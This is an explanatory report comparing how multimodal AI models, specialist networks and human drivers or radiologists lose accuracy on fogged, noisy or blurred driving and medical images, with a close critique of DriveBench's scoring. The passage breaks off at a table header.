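# Multimodal models, specialist networks and human experts on the same degraded driving and medical images

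## The three kinds of observer and what it means to show them the same image

Fog, darkness, motion and electronic noise make an image harder to read without changing what is in it, such as a pedestrian or a tumour. Three kinds of observer may have to work from such images: human drivers or clinicians, specialist networks, and multimodal models. A specialist network is a neural network trained for a single visual task, such as detecting pedestrians or classifying mammograms. A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Researchers compare the three on degraded images to learn how much accuracy each loses and whether they fail on the same images. Both results matter to anyone who has to check a machine's answer, because a person who misreads the same images as the machine is unlikely to catch its errors.

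### What each observer takes in and gives out

Two images serve as examples. One is a frame from a car's front camera on a foggy street, with a pedestrian at the kerb some way ahead. The other is a noisy mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) with a small cluster of microcalcifications, calcium deposits that look like white specks and can be a sign of cancer.

A multimodal model's image encoder cuts the foggy frame into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a visual token. Its language model then takes these tokens together with the words of a question, such as "Is there a pedestrian ahead?", and produces an answer piece by piece. General multimodal models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, both from 2024 and common in this research, do this for any photograph or document. Developers can train such a model further on road scenes or medical images to make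 a driving-tuned or medical multimodal model, which still answers in text.

A specialist network usually takes only the image, because its training has already fixed the question. Given the foggy frame, a detector returns boxes with a class and a score for each, and a segmentation network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. Given the mammogram, a classifier returns only a number between 0 and 1 for the chance of malignancy. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, a guide to designing human-versus-algorithm studies, gives the example of a pedestrian detector, which may separate people from street signs, though nobody should expect it to "know" what the signs say. A human driver, by contrast, cannot set aside what they know about how pedestrians behave.

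A driver normally watches a moving scene and responds by steering and braking. A clinician normally has several images and the patient's record, and writes a report. In an experiment, both tend to sit at a screen and pick an option.

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compares people with twelve multimodal models, also called vision-language models (VLMs), on DriveBench, a set of driving questions about corrupted camera frames. It labels two of the models, DriveLM and Dolphins, "Specialist". This label causes confusion because both are multimodal models tuned for driving, and DriveBench contains no detector.

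### Making a degraded image

The usual method starts from a clean image with a known answer and applies a formula. For fog, Xie and colleagues blend a layer of fractal noise, a cloud-like random pattern, over the frame. Noise can go in the same way. *Seeing without Looking* (2026), which examines whether benchmarks for multimodal models really test vision, mixes an image I with random noise N:

I′ = (1 − p) I + p N, with p = 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

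If a speck in the mammogram has brightness 0.9 and the tissue around it 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the difference is 0.4. At p = 0.5 the difference shrinks to 0.2, while noise spread evenly between 0 and 1 adds random variation with a standard deviation of about 0.14. At p = 0.75 the difference is 0.1 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so a speck one pixel wide can't be distinguished from the noise. At p = 1 the image is pure noise. The answer key still lists it as malignant, but an observer can only get that right by guessing.

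The severity of a degradation is easy to reproduce when a formula sets it. In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) darken street scenes by raising each pixel's brightness to the power 1.6, 2.2 or 3.0 and adding noise. Without the noise, this reduces a mid-grey of 0.5 to 0.33, 0.22 or 0.13. They also blur the frame horizontally over 7, 15 or 25 pixels to imitate motion, and cover about 8, 15 or 25% of it with a black rectangle. With three levels of each degradation, every clean frame has nine degraded versions.

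The same severity in pixels can affect images differently. Mammograms differ in resolution, so a blur ten pixels wide could hide a fine structure on one and leave it visible on another. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, avoided this by setting blur in millimetres on the breast. Their filter weakens fine detail but preserves coarse structure. They define its severity by a cutoff frequency, in cycles per millimetre, at which the filter reduces a pattern to 0.607 of its original strength, and they convert that cutoff separately for each image.

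An image degraded by a formula may no longer show what a person needs to answer the question. For *MedQ-Deg*, a benchmark of degraded medical images for multimodal models, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) showed three board-certified radiologists a continuous range of each degradation. The radiologists marked one threshold at which the diagnostic features remain intact and a second at which diagnosis is difficult but still feasible. They then reviewed the degraded image–question pairs and removed about 8.3% of them, either because the degradation had destroyed the evidence or because a reader could answer from the text alone. The radiologists judged the remaining pairs readable, but the comparison tables contain only models' scores, so the benchmark compares the models with an expected human standard rather than a measured one.

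Researchers can also collect images that were poor when taken, such as a street in real fog or a mammogram blurred because the patient moved. These images are realistic, but there is seldom a clean image of the same moment to compare them with, and foggy days differ from clear ones in traffic and light as well as in visibility. For medical images, Makino and colleagues argue that scans from a different hospital would make a realistic test, but that nobody could say what information had changed between the two hospitals. They preferred a degradation whose effect they could describe exactly, even if it was less clinically realistic.

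### Why identical pixels can make different tests

Even when all three observers receive the same file, the test may be unequal, and the inequality can create an apparent difference between them. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) found that a previously reported difference in object recognition between people and networks no longer held under more equitable conditions. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* raises the general concern, which it credits to Firestone, that an observer's performance on a task may not reveal its competence if people and machines receive the task in different ways.

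Many multimodal encoders accept a limited number of pixels or tokens, so software shrinks large images before the model processes them. If a frame 1,600 pixels wide is reduced to 336, a pedestrian 40 pixels tall shrinks to about 8 pixels, and a seven-pixel smear to about one and a half. Each new pixel represents roughly 23 old ones, and if the software averages them, noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel falls by a factor of nearly 5. Resizing may therefore almost eliminate both the grain that bothers a person at full resolution and the pedestrian. *Seeing without Looking* applies its degradations before each model's own preprocessing, so the models start with the same file but receive different final inputs. Cheng and Li hold the visual token budget fixed for the models that generate text. Radiologists, by contrast, often have to zoom in a long way to see microcalcifications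 at all, as Makino and colleagues point out.

A network receives the image as numbers, while a person sees it on a display that may be small, dim or badly placed, when fog has already lowered the contrast. Viewing time is harder to equate. As Funke and colleagues note, the timing of a stimulus has no direct equivalent in an algorithm that keeps no state from one moment to the next, so a human accuracy figure means little without the viewing time allowed. A driver at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in a second and gets only a glance at the foggy kerb. Someone answering questions about the same frame at a desk can study it, so their accuracy will probably differ from the driver's. Xie and colleagues also collected no demographic data, so nobody can tell whether their participants were drivers.

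A single still frame lacks context that a driver would have. In the driving questions that Xie and colleagues started from, some answers ("turn left", "turn right") depend on earlier frames or on a barely visible turn signal. They removed cases that relied heavily on such context and gave priority to frames that GPT-4o could interpret, though they kept some that people could answer and GPT-4o could not. Removing the context-dependent cases was reasonable, but favoring frames that GPT-4o could interpret probably makes its results look better.

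In ordinary mammography screening, a radiologist can usually compare the new images with earlier ones and consult the patient's history. Makino and colleagues showed their radiologists all the views of both breasts together, but mention no earlier images or patient history. Their networks processed each image separately, cropped to a standard size. The radiologists therefore had more information than the networks, but apparently less than they would have at work.

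The wording of a question can give away its answer. DriveBench questions identify an object by its camera and its coordinates in the frame, and most vehicles ahead of a car are driving straight on. Someone who knew only that the object was in the middle of the front view could guess "going ahead" and often be right. Researchers therefore measure a no-image score by asking the same question with a black image or none. Even when a model is given an image, its answer may not depend on it. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurred images in seven steps for three small open models. Many answers stayed the same at every step, even when the outlines of objects could no longer be made out.

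The form of the answer matters as much. In DriveBench, people only chose an option, while the models also had to explain their choice. A second language model graded the answers, and on the perception questions its instructions allowed at most 50 points out of 100 for a correct choice without an explanation. On clean frames, people answered 93.3% of these questions correctly but scored 47.67. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair and also report plain accuracy.

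Cheng and Li had the opposite problem when they asked Qwen2-VL whether it was safe to proceed, because they counted every noncommittal reply as a failure. On clean frames, only 4% of its replies contained a decision that their software could extract, and the recorded failure rate was 100%, so fog could not have raised it. Comparing radiologists with networks poses a milder form of the problem. Makino and colleagues' radiologists answered yes or no for each breast, while the networks gave a continuous score, which carries more information about a borderline case.

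### Reading one mammogram nine times

People and networks differ even more in how repetition affects them. A radiologist who has found the cluster of specks on a sharp mammogram will remember where it was when shown a blurred copy, so the second reading tests memory. Showing the blurred copy first hardly helps, because a suspicion formed on it carries over to the sharp one. A trained network with fixed weights carries nothing from one image to the next. It also does not tire, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* observes, so researchers can run it on every version of every image.

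Makino and colleagues had ten radiologists read the same 720 exams, each exam once, at a blur severity drawn at random from nine, including the unblurred original. The networks processed every exam at all nine severities. This gives 6,480 combinations of exam and severity, of which each radiologist covered a ninth. If the draws were independent, about three in ten combinations had no human reading. A statistical model fills these gaps by estimating the chance of a "malignant" verdict from the type of lesion, the particular exam, the severity and the reader's habits. The human results at each severity are therefore partly inferred, and they are only as reliable as the assumption that these four influences add up on a log-odds scale.

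Xie and colleagues used a weaker safeguard. They drew 15 of their 200 frames for the human test and lowered the chance of picking a frame again once it had appeared under another corruption. This makes leakage less likely but doesn't rule it out, and 15 frames is a small sample for drawing conclusions about people.

### Which pairs researchers have compared

No study found so far, in driving or in medicine, tests all three kinds of observer on the same degraded images. The studies found compare two kinds at a time.

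| Observers on the same degraded images | Driving | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal model and people | Xie and colleagues | Liu and colleagues, indirectly: radiologists set the severities but have no score |
| Specialist network and people | None of the studies above | Makino and colleagues |
| Multimodal model and specialist network | Cheng and Li | None of the studies above |
| All three | None found | None found |

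The blank for specialist networks and people in driving does not mean that no one has run such a test. In medicine, Liu and colleagues list separate robustness benchmarks for classifiers and segmentation networks, but these use different images and tasks from their own, so the scores cannot be compared directly.

Cheng and Li gave segmentation networks and multimodal models the same frames but different tasks. The networks labelled pixels, while the multimodal models described the scene or judged its safety, and the tasks share no common score. Of the three models they call vision-language models, only Qwen2-VL writes answers; CLIP and SigLIP match images to candidate phrases. Two of the three segmentation networks also have identical reported accuracy, to two decimals, at five of the nine degraded settings. This may well be a copying error, so the study is more useful for its pairing of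 networks and multimodal models on the same frames than for its figures.

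## How a loss of accuracy is measured and compared

The simplest measure of how much fog or noise reduces an observer's accuracy is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on degraded versions of the same images. Some researchers instead report the accuracy retained, which is accuracy on the degraded images as a percentage of accuracy on the clean ones. Neither measure accounts for questions that the observer could have answered without an image, so a model that doesn't use its images can appear the most robust.

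Suppose a person, a specialist network and a multimodal model answer the same three-option question about a set of driving frames. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Observer (invented) | Clean | Degraded | No image | Accuracy drop | Accuracy retained | Image-derived share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 93% | 75% | 33% | 18 points | 81% | 70% |
| Specialist network | 80% | 60% | 33% | 20 points | 75% | 57% |
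| Multimodal model | 60% | 59% | 59% | 1 point | 98% | 0% |

The model has by far the smallest drop and retains the most accuracy. But it scores 59% with no image, so the images added only one point to its accuracy, which it lost in the fog.

### How much is lost and how much is left

The person in this example loses 18 points and the model loses one, but the person still answers 16 more questions in every hundred correctly on the degraded images. Sensitivity is how much accuracy an observer loses, and level is how accurate it still is on the degraded images. A hospital deciding who should read a noisy scan needs to know the level. Sensitivity shows whether a good result on clean images is likely to hold up on poor ones, and gives a clue to which image features the observer was using. Two observers with equal drops in accuracy may still fail on different images, and error consistency measures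 how much their failures overlap.

The best-known measure of robustness, the mean corruption error, mixes the two. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, along with ImageNet-C, a set of everyday photographs under 15 corruptions at five severities each. For each corruption, they add up a network's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The division stops a hard corruption such as fog from outweighing a mild one such as a change in brightness. They then average the 15 ratios, so AlexNet scores 100% and a lower score is better.

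ResNet-50, a later classifier, scores 76.7%. On clean images it made little more than half as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so corruption narrowed its lead. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative score, which compares how far each network's error rises above its own clean error. ResNet-50 scores 105.0% on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet, so although it was much more accurate on corrupted images, corruption raised its error by about as much. They concluded that most of the apparent progress in robustness up to then was progress in accuracy.

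Any ratio of this kind also depends on the reference model. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) uses OpenAI's CLIP as the reference instead of AlexNet. BioMedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP, then has a mean corruption error of 112% on one set of blood-cell images and 372% on one set of retinal photographs. BioMedCLIP identified only about 8% of the degraded blood cells correctly, but its ratio there is low because CLIP identified only 18%. On the retinal photographs, CLIP's error rate can have been at most about 27%, because with any higher rate, a ratio of 372% would put BioMedCLIP's error rate above 100%.

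The same blood-cell images provide a real example of a model that loses more accuracy than another but remains more accurate. CLIP lost no accuracy, scoring 17.8% on clean images and 18.4% on degraded ones. Imam and colleagues also tuned a version of BioMedCLIP on a tenth of the clean training images. Its error ratios imply that its accuracy fell by about 37 points, from about 80% on clean images to about 43% on degraded ones, but it was still right more than twice as often as CLIP on the degraded images.

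### Subtracting what the words alone can earn

The last column of the invented table removes the part of each score that didn't come from the image:

image-derived share retained = (degraded − no-image) / (clean − no-image).

For the person, this share is (75 − 33) / (93 − 33) = 42/60, or 70%. It is 27/47, or 57%, for the network and 0/1, or 0%, for the model. Suppose an observer who can't see the answer responds as it would with no image. The share is then the fraction of the answers it could see in the original images that it can still see in the degraded ones. The share can be negative, because a degraded image may mislead an observer into doing worse than it would with no image.

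The model's 0% doesn't show how sensitive its vision is, because the model had almost no image-derived accuracy to lose. The denominator is only one point, which is less than the standard error of about 1.5 points for an accuracy near 60% on 1,000 questions.

*MedQA-MM* (2026) tests models on medical questions with only the answer options, then with the question text added, and then with the image as well. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scores 31.4% from the options alone, 56.6% with the question and 68.0% with the image, so the image adds 11.4 points. Google's medical model MedGemma-4B scores 36.0% with the options and question, and 38.5% with the image. Noise that hid the whole image would lower MedGemma-4B's score by about 2.5 points if the model then did as well as it does with no image.

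*PSF-Med* (2026), a test of medical multimodal models, gets a no-image score by replacing the image with a plain white square. It repeats this with random noise as a check, and the two results agree to within 2%. It also gives the model another patient's image and records whether the answer changes. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) leaves the image out. Like *MedQA-MM*, it also tests models on the answer choices alone, since the choices can hint at the correct answer even without the question.

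The score without images can also come from a different model, which is a cruder comparison but can still be informative. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3% on 2,548 questions about chest X-rays, and only three multimodal systems beat it. The study therefore also scores the models on the 1,976 questions that do need the image. For these, it calculates accuracy separately for each correct answer and averages the results, so a model that always answers "yes" gets 50% on yes-or-no questions however common "yes" is.

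People also have a no-image score, which may differ from chance. Xie and colleagues built DriveBench from driving questions in which "going straight" was the answer to 78.6% of those about the car's own next movement, and they then rebalanced the set. If the person in the invented example scored 59% without the image instead of 33%, the share retained would be 16/34, or 47%, which is lower than the network's 57%. Researchers who want to compare shares therefore have to test people without the image as well.

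### Floors and ceilings

The no-image score acts as a floor. Once an observer reaches it, further noise can't lower its accuracy much, so comparing observers at that severity doesn't show which is more robust. CLIP was probably near its floor on blood cells before any degradation. Accuracy also has a ceiling, so two observers may both get 99% of lightly fogged frames right even though one is close to failing and the other has plenty of margin.

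For *LAION-C*, a benchmark of artificially distorted photographs, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) set five intensities for each distortion so that accuracy would range from nearly perfect down to chance. They argue that the earlier benchmark ImageNet-C has become too easy, since recent models' average accuracy on it stays near or above 60%.

Even between floor and ceiling, the choice of scale affects how observers compare. The statistical model of Makino and colleagues treats the effect of blur as a shift in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of one answer divided by the chance of the other. If the same approach is applied to accuracy, a shift of −1 takes one observer from 95% to about 87% and another from 50% to about 27%. The two are equally sensitive on the log-odds scale, but the second loses about three times as many percentage points. An observer that starts near the ceiling therefore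 tends to look robust in percentage points, so a claim that one observer is more sensitive than another is safer when it holds on both scales.

### Ranking patients and recalling them

Accuracy is a poor measure for screening, because most people are healthy and a reader who called everyone healthy would nearly always be right. Studies of specialist networks often use the AUC, the probability that the network gives a diseased case a higher score than a healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and it doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a case diseased.

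Because the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, it can miss changes that affect patients. If noise lowers the score of every mammogram by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but fewer cancers pass the threshold for recall, at which a clinic calls the patient back for more tests. Makino and colleagues separately measure how far blur pushes predictions up or down and how well the predictions still distinguish malignant cases from others. The AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of cancer.

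The AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of cancers caught against the share of healthy patients recalled. Radiologists' yes-or-no recall decisions give only one point on that curve, so their AUC can depend on an assumption about the rest of it. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) compares radiologists with a specialist network on undegraded mammograms. The radiologists caught 66% of cancers and recalled 11% of healthy patients. If their curve is assumed to have the same general form as the network's, as in the study, their AUC is 0.85, against the network's 0.91. Joining their one point to the corners of the plot with straight lines would give 0.78. The network is ahead either way, but its lead is more than twice as large with the straight lines.

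Comparing decisions avoids the assumed curve but requires a common operating point. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, which also used undegraded images, found that radiologists caught 69.9% of cancers and a specialist network 67.1%. (Medical papers call this share sensitivity, a term this report uses differently.) These rates are close, but the radiologists recalled 22.5% of all examinations and the network 7.1%, so the two were not at a common operating point. Specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly identified as healthy, was 77.6% for the radiologists and 93.0% for the network.

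Researchers can remove this difference by moving the network's threshold until its specificity equals the readers'. When *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* did this, the network identified 92.1% of the breasts with cancer and the average human reader 87.5%, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. When it counted lesions instead of breasts, the figures were 90.9% and 83.2%, and the gap was clear. A reader who recalls the right breast because of the wrong spot gets credit only when breasts are counted.

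Degradation can also change specificity, so researchers must choose whether to reset the threshold at each severity. Resetting it shows how well the network can still tell sick patients from healthy ones. If they keep the threshold set on clean images, the result shows how the network would perform in a clinic where nobody resets it. That performance will often be worse, but it is probably more relevant to a hospital.

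### Whether the evidence has gone or only looks unfamiliar

An observer may fail on a blurred image for two reasons. The blur may have removed the evidence (information loss), in which case no amount of training would help. Or the evidence may still be there, but in a form that did not appear in the observer's training images (distribution shift).

Researchers can estimate how much of a loss comes from distribution shift by retraining the network on images degraded in the same way and seeing how much of the loss remains. Li and colleagues did this with a large image classifier and about 336,000 distorted training photographs. The classifier had scored 99.8% on clean images and 51.2% on images broken up into bent vertical lines. After retraining, it scored 93.6% on the broken-up images, so most of the drop had come from distribution shift. On photographs covered with patches of other images,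 which can hide the object, its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, still about 32 points below its clean score.

Those 32 points are an upper limit on the information lost, because a better network or more training might recover some of them. However, Li and colleagues think the retrained classifier probably relied on cues that people don't use, so the degraded images may keep evidence that a network can use but a person can't.

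Makino and colleagues applied the test to mammograms. For microcalcifications, which appear as white specks, networks trained on blurred images still lost much of their ability to separate malignant from other cases, so the blur had removed information they needed. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, retraining brought performance back to about the level on sharp images, so most of the original loss was distribution shift. Retraining radiologists on blurred mammograms isn't practical, so a drop in their accuracy may combine both kinds of loss in unknown proportions. Makino and colleagues tried to limit the effect of distribution shift by choosing a blur that leaves no visible artefacts. They reported results for networks with and without retraining because it is arguable which makes the fairer comparison.

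Perhaps nobody knows which kinds of image degradation are new to a multimodal model. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, so that the test would measure how networks perform on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues found similar blur, noise and weather effects in LAION, a huge collection of images from the web. A general model trained on such data may lose less accuracy on a foggy frame than a specialist network trained on clear ones, simply because its training data included fog.

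### Averages over unlike cases

An average over different kinds of case can hide or even reverse a difference between observers, which is called Simpson's paradox. In this invented example, a network and a group of radiologists each read 100 mammograms, first sharp and then blurred, but the network's set has a different mix of lesions from the radiologists' set.

| Lesion type (invented) | Network: cases | Network: accuracy drop | Radiologists: cases | Radiologists: accuracy drop |
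|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications | 20 | 30 points | 80 | 25 points |
| Soft tissue lesions | 80 | 10 points | 20 | 5 points |
| All | 100 | 14 points | 100 | 21 points |

The radiologists lose less accuracy than the network on each type of case but more overall, because most of their cases are of the type that blur harms more. This reversal can only happen when observers see different mixes of cases, so giving every observer the same images prevents it. An average can still hide a difference between observers. If one observer loses 20 points on microcalcifications and none on soft tissue lesions, and another loses 10 on each, both lose 10 points overall on an even mix.

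When Makino and colleagues merged their two lesion types, radiologists and networks appeared about equally robust, although blur harmed only the networks on soft tissue lesions. A model's overall score without the image can hide a similar difference. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, models without the image score close to chance overall. MedGemma-4B scores near chance because it almost always chooses "no pathology seen", which makes it very accurate on normal scans and nearly always wrong on abnormal ones.

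Splitting the data soon makes rare groups too small to measure. Of the 1,440 breasts in Makino and colleagues' study, 62 had cancer. Their analysis of soft tissue lesions included only 30 malignant cases, even after they combined masses, asymmetries and distortions of the tissue. A single changed answer would therefore move the share of cancers caught in that group by more than three percentage points.

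## Driving questions: multimodal models and people on the same corrupted camera frames

Xie and colleagues' DriveBench tests both people and multimodal models on corrupted driving frames. On questions about how other road users are moving, people lose about a third of their accuracy when the frames are corrupted, while GPT-4o loses almost none. But GPT-4o does as well with a black image as with the real one, so its stable accuracy is poor evidence that it can interpret foggy images.

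### What DriveBench asks

DriveBench contains 200 keyframes, or moments picked out of recorded drives, with up to six camera views each. The keyframes come from DriveLM, an earlier set of driving questions that shares its name with one of the models tested. The 1,261 questions in DriveBench cover four tasks: perception (what is around the car and how those things are moving), prediction (what the car will have to deal with next), planning (which actions would be safe) and behaviour (how the car itself will steer and how fast it will go).

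Most of these questions need a written answer, but people took only the multiple-choice ones, 200 on perception with three options each and 200 on behaviour with four. A typical perception question is whether the object at a given point in the rear camera image (54% of the way across and 56% of the way down) is turning left, going ahead or turning right.

Xie and colleagues apply 15 corruptions:

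- brightness, darkness, snow, fog and rain
- water splashes and obstacles on the lens
- crashed cameras, lost frames and altered colour saturation
- motion blur and zoom blur
- bit errors, a reduced colour palette and heavy video compression

Two of these corruptions turn pictures black: a camera crash does this to the pictures from particular cameras, and lost frames do it at random. The other corruptions alter the picture without removing it.

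The twelve models are GPT-4o, nine open general models and two driving-tuned ones, DriveLM and Dolphins. All date from 2024 or earlier. Each model answered the questions with clean frames, with frames altered by each of the 15 corruptions, and with a black image.

### How much people and GPT-4o lose

Xie and colleagues mainly report a grading model's scores out of 100. On perception questions, people's average score falls from 47.67 on clean frames to 38.32 on corrupted ones, and GPT-4o's goes from 35.37 to 35.25. On behaviour questions, people's average falls from 69.51 to 54.09, and GPT-4o's goes from 45.40 to 44.33. These scores have several problems, described below, and accuracy on the multiple-choice questions is easier to interpret. The means in this table average the published figures for the 15 corruptions.

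| Frames | People, perception | GPT-4o, perception | People, behaviour | GPT-4o, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.3% | 59.0% | 66.7% | 25.5% |
| Rain | 80.0% | 59.5% | 73.3% | 25.0% |
| Motion blur | 80.0% | 57.5% | 66.7% | 23.5% |
| Darkness | 53.3% | 63.5% | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| Lost frames | 40.0% | 51.5% | 40.0% | 28.5% |
| Zoom blur | 40.0% | 52.0% | 33.3% | 24.0% |
| Fog | 33.3% | 61.0% | 53.3% | 23.5% |
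| Mean of all 15 corruptions | 60.9% | 56.7% | 54.7% | 24.5% |
| Black image | not tested | 59.5% | not tested | 24.0% |

On perception questions, corruption lowers accuracy by an average of 32 points for people and about 2 for GPT-4o. People are still slightly more accurate on average, but they do better than GPT-4o under only eight of the corruptions and worse under seven, including fog and darkness. On behaviour questions, people do better under all 15. GPT-4o's small drop on these questions is not evidence of robustness, because its accuracy on clean frames is only 25.5%, about what guessing among four options would give.

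### How a model answers with a black image

GPT-4o answers 59.5% of the perception questions correctly with a black image, half a point more than with the clean frame. Because the clean image added no accuracy, the share of image-derived accuracy retained is not meaningful here. The image may still have changed individual answers, making about as many wrong as it corrected.

Part of the 59.5% comes from the most common answer, "going ahead", which is correct for half of the perception questions even after Xie and colleagues rebalanced the set. Both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 give that answer practically every time, so they score exactly 50% on clean frames, under every corruption and with a black image.

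Without an image, GPT-4o scores 9.5 points higher than that, a gap that is hard to explain by chance on 200 questions. The gain probably comes from the camera name and the coordinates, which can point to a turn as well as to "going ahead". Xie and colleagues plotted Qwen2-VL-7B's no-image answers against the positions named in the questions, and suggest that the model relies on these cues to guess.

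A model's explanation can hide the fact that the model is guessing. When the larger Qwen2-VL-72B was given a black image and asked about the object behind the car, it answered "going ahead" and explained that nothing visible suggested a turn. The grading model gave this answer 75 out of 100, the same score as Qwen's answer with the clean frame. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) also describes cases where a model answered driving questions from what is usually true without properly inspecting the image.

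Written answers are even easier to produce without an image, because general advice to drive cautiously is rarely wrong. In one planning example, Qwen2-VL-72B mistook a motorcycle in the clean frame for a stop sign, recommended stopping and got 43 points. With a black image, it assumed the object was a pedestrian or something stationary, recommended slowing down or stopping, and got 77. On prediction and planning, GPT-4o scored about 95% as high with a black image as with clean frames.

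Some models do much worse on perception when the image is black. Qwen2-VL-72B falls from 60.0% to 23.5%, Phi-3 from 54.5% to 17.5% and LLaVA-NeXT from 55.0% to 34.5%. Replies that no image is visible could produce these falls, so they don't show that these models use the image while GPT-4o doesn't. Qwen2-VL-72B stays between 55% and 62% under most corruptions and drops sharply only for crashed cameras (39.0%) and lost frames (29.5%), which both involve black pictures. It may answer "going ahead" whenever there is something to see, and choose a different option or no valid option when the picture is black. Showing the model a different street would be a better test of whether it uses the image than showing it a black one.

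Results from the driving-tuned models are also inconclusive. DriveLM averages about 41% on behaviour questions under corruption and 25.5% with a black image, so it seems to use the frames. But Xie and colleagues took their keyframes from the DriveLM training set and fine-tuned the DriveLM model on the same dataset, so it had probably already been trained on these scenes. Dolphins, tuned on other driving recordings, answers only 7% of the perception questions correctly on clean frames. This is far below chance, so many of its replies probably matched none of the options.

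### How far to trust the human scores

Every human accuracy in DriveBench's detailed results is a multiple of one fifteenth. Each condition had 15 keyframes, which suggests one answer per frame, so the 93.3% on clean frames is 14 correct answers out of 15 and the 33.3% in fog is 5. Xie and colleagues don't report how many people took the test, so the "human" score could come from a few people or even one.

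With so few answers, only the larger differences are informative. If each condition has 15 answers, people got 14 of 15 perception questions right on clean frames and 137 of 225 on corrupted ones, a gap that chance would seldom produce. On behaviour questions they got 10 of 15 and 123 of 225, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The ranking of corruptions is even less reliable. People got one more behaviour question right in rain than on clean frames.

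GPT-4o was also tested on all 200 keyframes, but people saw only small samples of them, and Xie and colleagues report no model scores for just those samples. If they drew a new sample for each condition, as their description suggests, some corruptions may have got harder scenes than others. Sixteen samples of 15 would also require 240 keyframes, so some of the 200 would have had to appear more than once, despite the safeguard against repeats.

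In fog, people scored 33.3%, which is chance for three options. They would have scored about 50% if they had known that "going ahead" was the most common answer and chosen it whenever they couldn't see. Part of the drop in people's scores therefore reflects how they guess when they can't see. Xie and colleagues didn't test people on black images, so nobody knows how large that part is.

Human accuracy also depends on how the scene is displayed. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) reports a best human accuracy of 65% when people watched a short animation and 56% when they saw the same kind of sequence as a collage. That nine-point gap is larger than the 5.5-point gap between the overall human baseline (62.5%) and the best model, Qwen-VL-Max (57%).

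Some wrong answers have causes other than failing to see the image clearly. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which introduces a driving-tuned model, reports that many reference answers in driving question sets can't be inferred from the images. Predicting what a car will do next from a single moment is also hard, even when the image is clear. People got only two thirds of DriveBench's behaviour questions right on clean frames, although the filtering of those frames should have helped both people and GPT-4o.

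### Why the grades point the other way

People gave no explanations, so under the printed rubric they could get at most 50 for a correct perception answer. The main table also compares people's multiple-choice grades with GPT-4o's average over multiple-choice and written questions. On multiple choice alone, GPT-4o's perception grade is 41.87 on clean frames and averages 41.7 on corrupted ones. People's grades for the individual corruptions average 32.4, but the printed average is 38.32. Averaging first within the five groups of corruption gives 32.32, so one digit is probably a misprint. GPT-4o's grade on corrupted perception questions is therefore about nine points higher than people's, even though people are more accurate by about four points. GPT-4o's higher grade comes from its explanations, some of which describe things it could not have seen.

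The behaviour grades have a different problem: people scored too high for the printed rubric. They answered two thirds of the questions correctly and gave no explanations, which should have earned them about 33 points, but the main table lists 69.51. In the detailed results, their grade is 65.00 on clean images and is identical to their accuracy under rain, snow and several other corruptions, so a correct choice alone must have earned about 100 points. The behaviour questions probably had a separate rubric, since the text applies the printed one to perception questions, though its caption covers all multiple-choice questions. Whatever the reason, the human grades of 47.67 on perception and 69.51 on behaviour are not on the same scale.

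The 69.51 also appears, rounded to 69.5%, as people's *accuracy* on clean behaviour questions in the comparison with black images. No number of correct answers out of fifteen gives 69.5%, and the detailed accuracy table lists 66.7%.

The main finding still holds because it doesn't depend on the grades. People's perception accuracy fell a long way, while GPT-4o's barely changed. In their early abstract, Xie and colleagues describe the models as highly sensitive to corruption, which fits a few of them, such as LLaVA-NeXT, but not GPT-4o. In the abstract of the version they presented at a 2025 computer vision conference, they instead write that models can recognise corruption but acknowledge it only when asked.

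### Questions that need the picture more

If the wording of the questions keeps accuracy flat, accuracy should drop more on questions that depend more on the picture. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this with newer models. The study tested five multimodal models of up to 10 billion parameters, but no people, under glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion. Three of the models are general (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B) and two are tuned for driving (DriveFusionQA-4B and Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5-10B).

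One question set, DrivingVQA, comes from French driving theory tests. On 1,000 of its questions, none of the four corruptions changed any of the five models' accuracy by more than 2.2 points. Qwen3.5-9B scored 55.8% on clean images and between 53.8% and 56.4% on corrupted ones. Another set, NuScenes-QA-mini, asks whether objects are present, how many there are and how they compare. These questions are hard to answer from knowledge of traffic rules.

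| NuScenes-QA-mini accuracy | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
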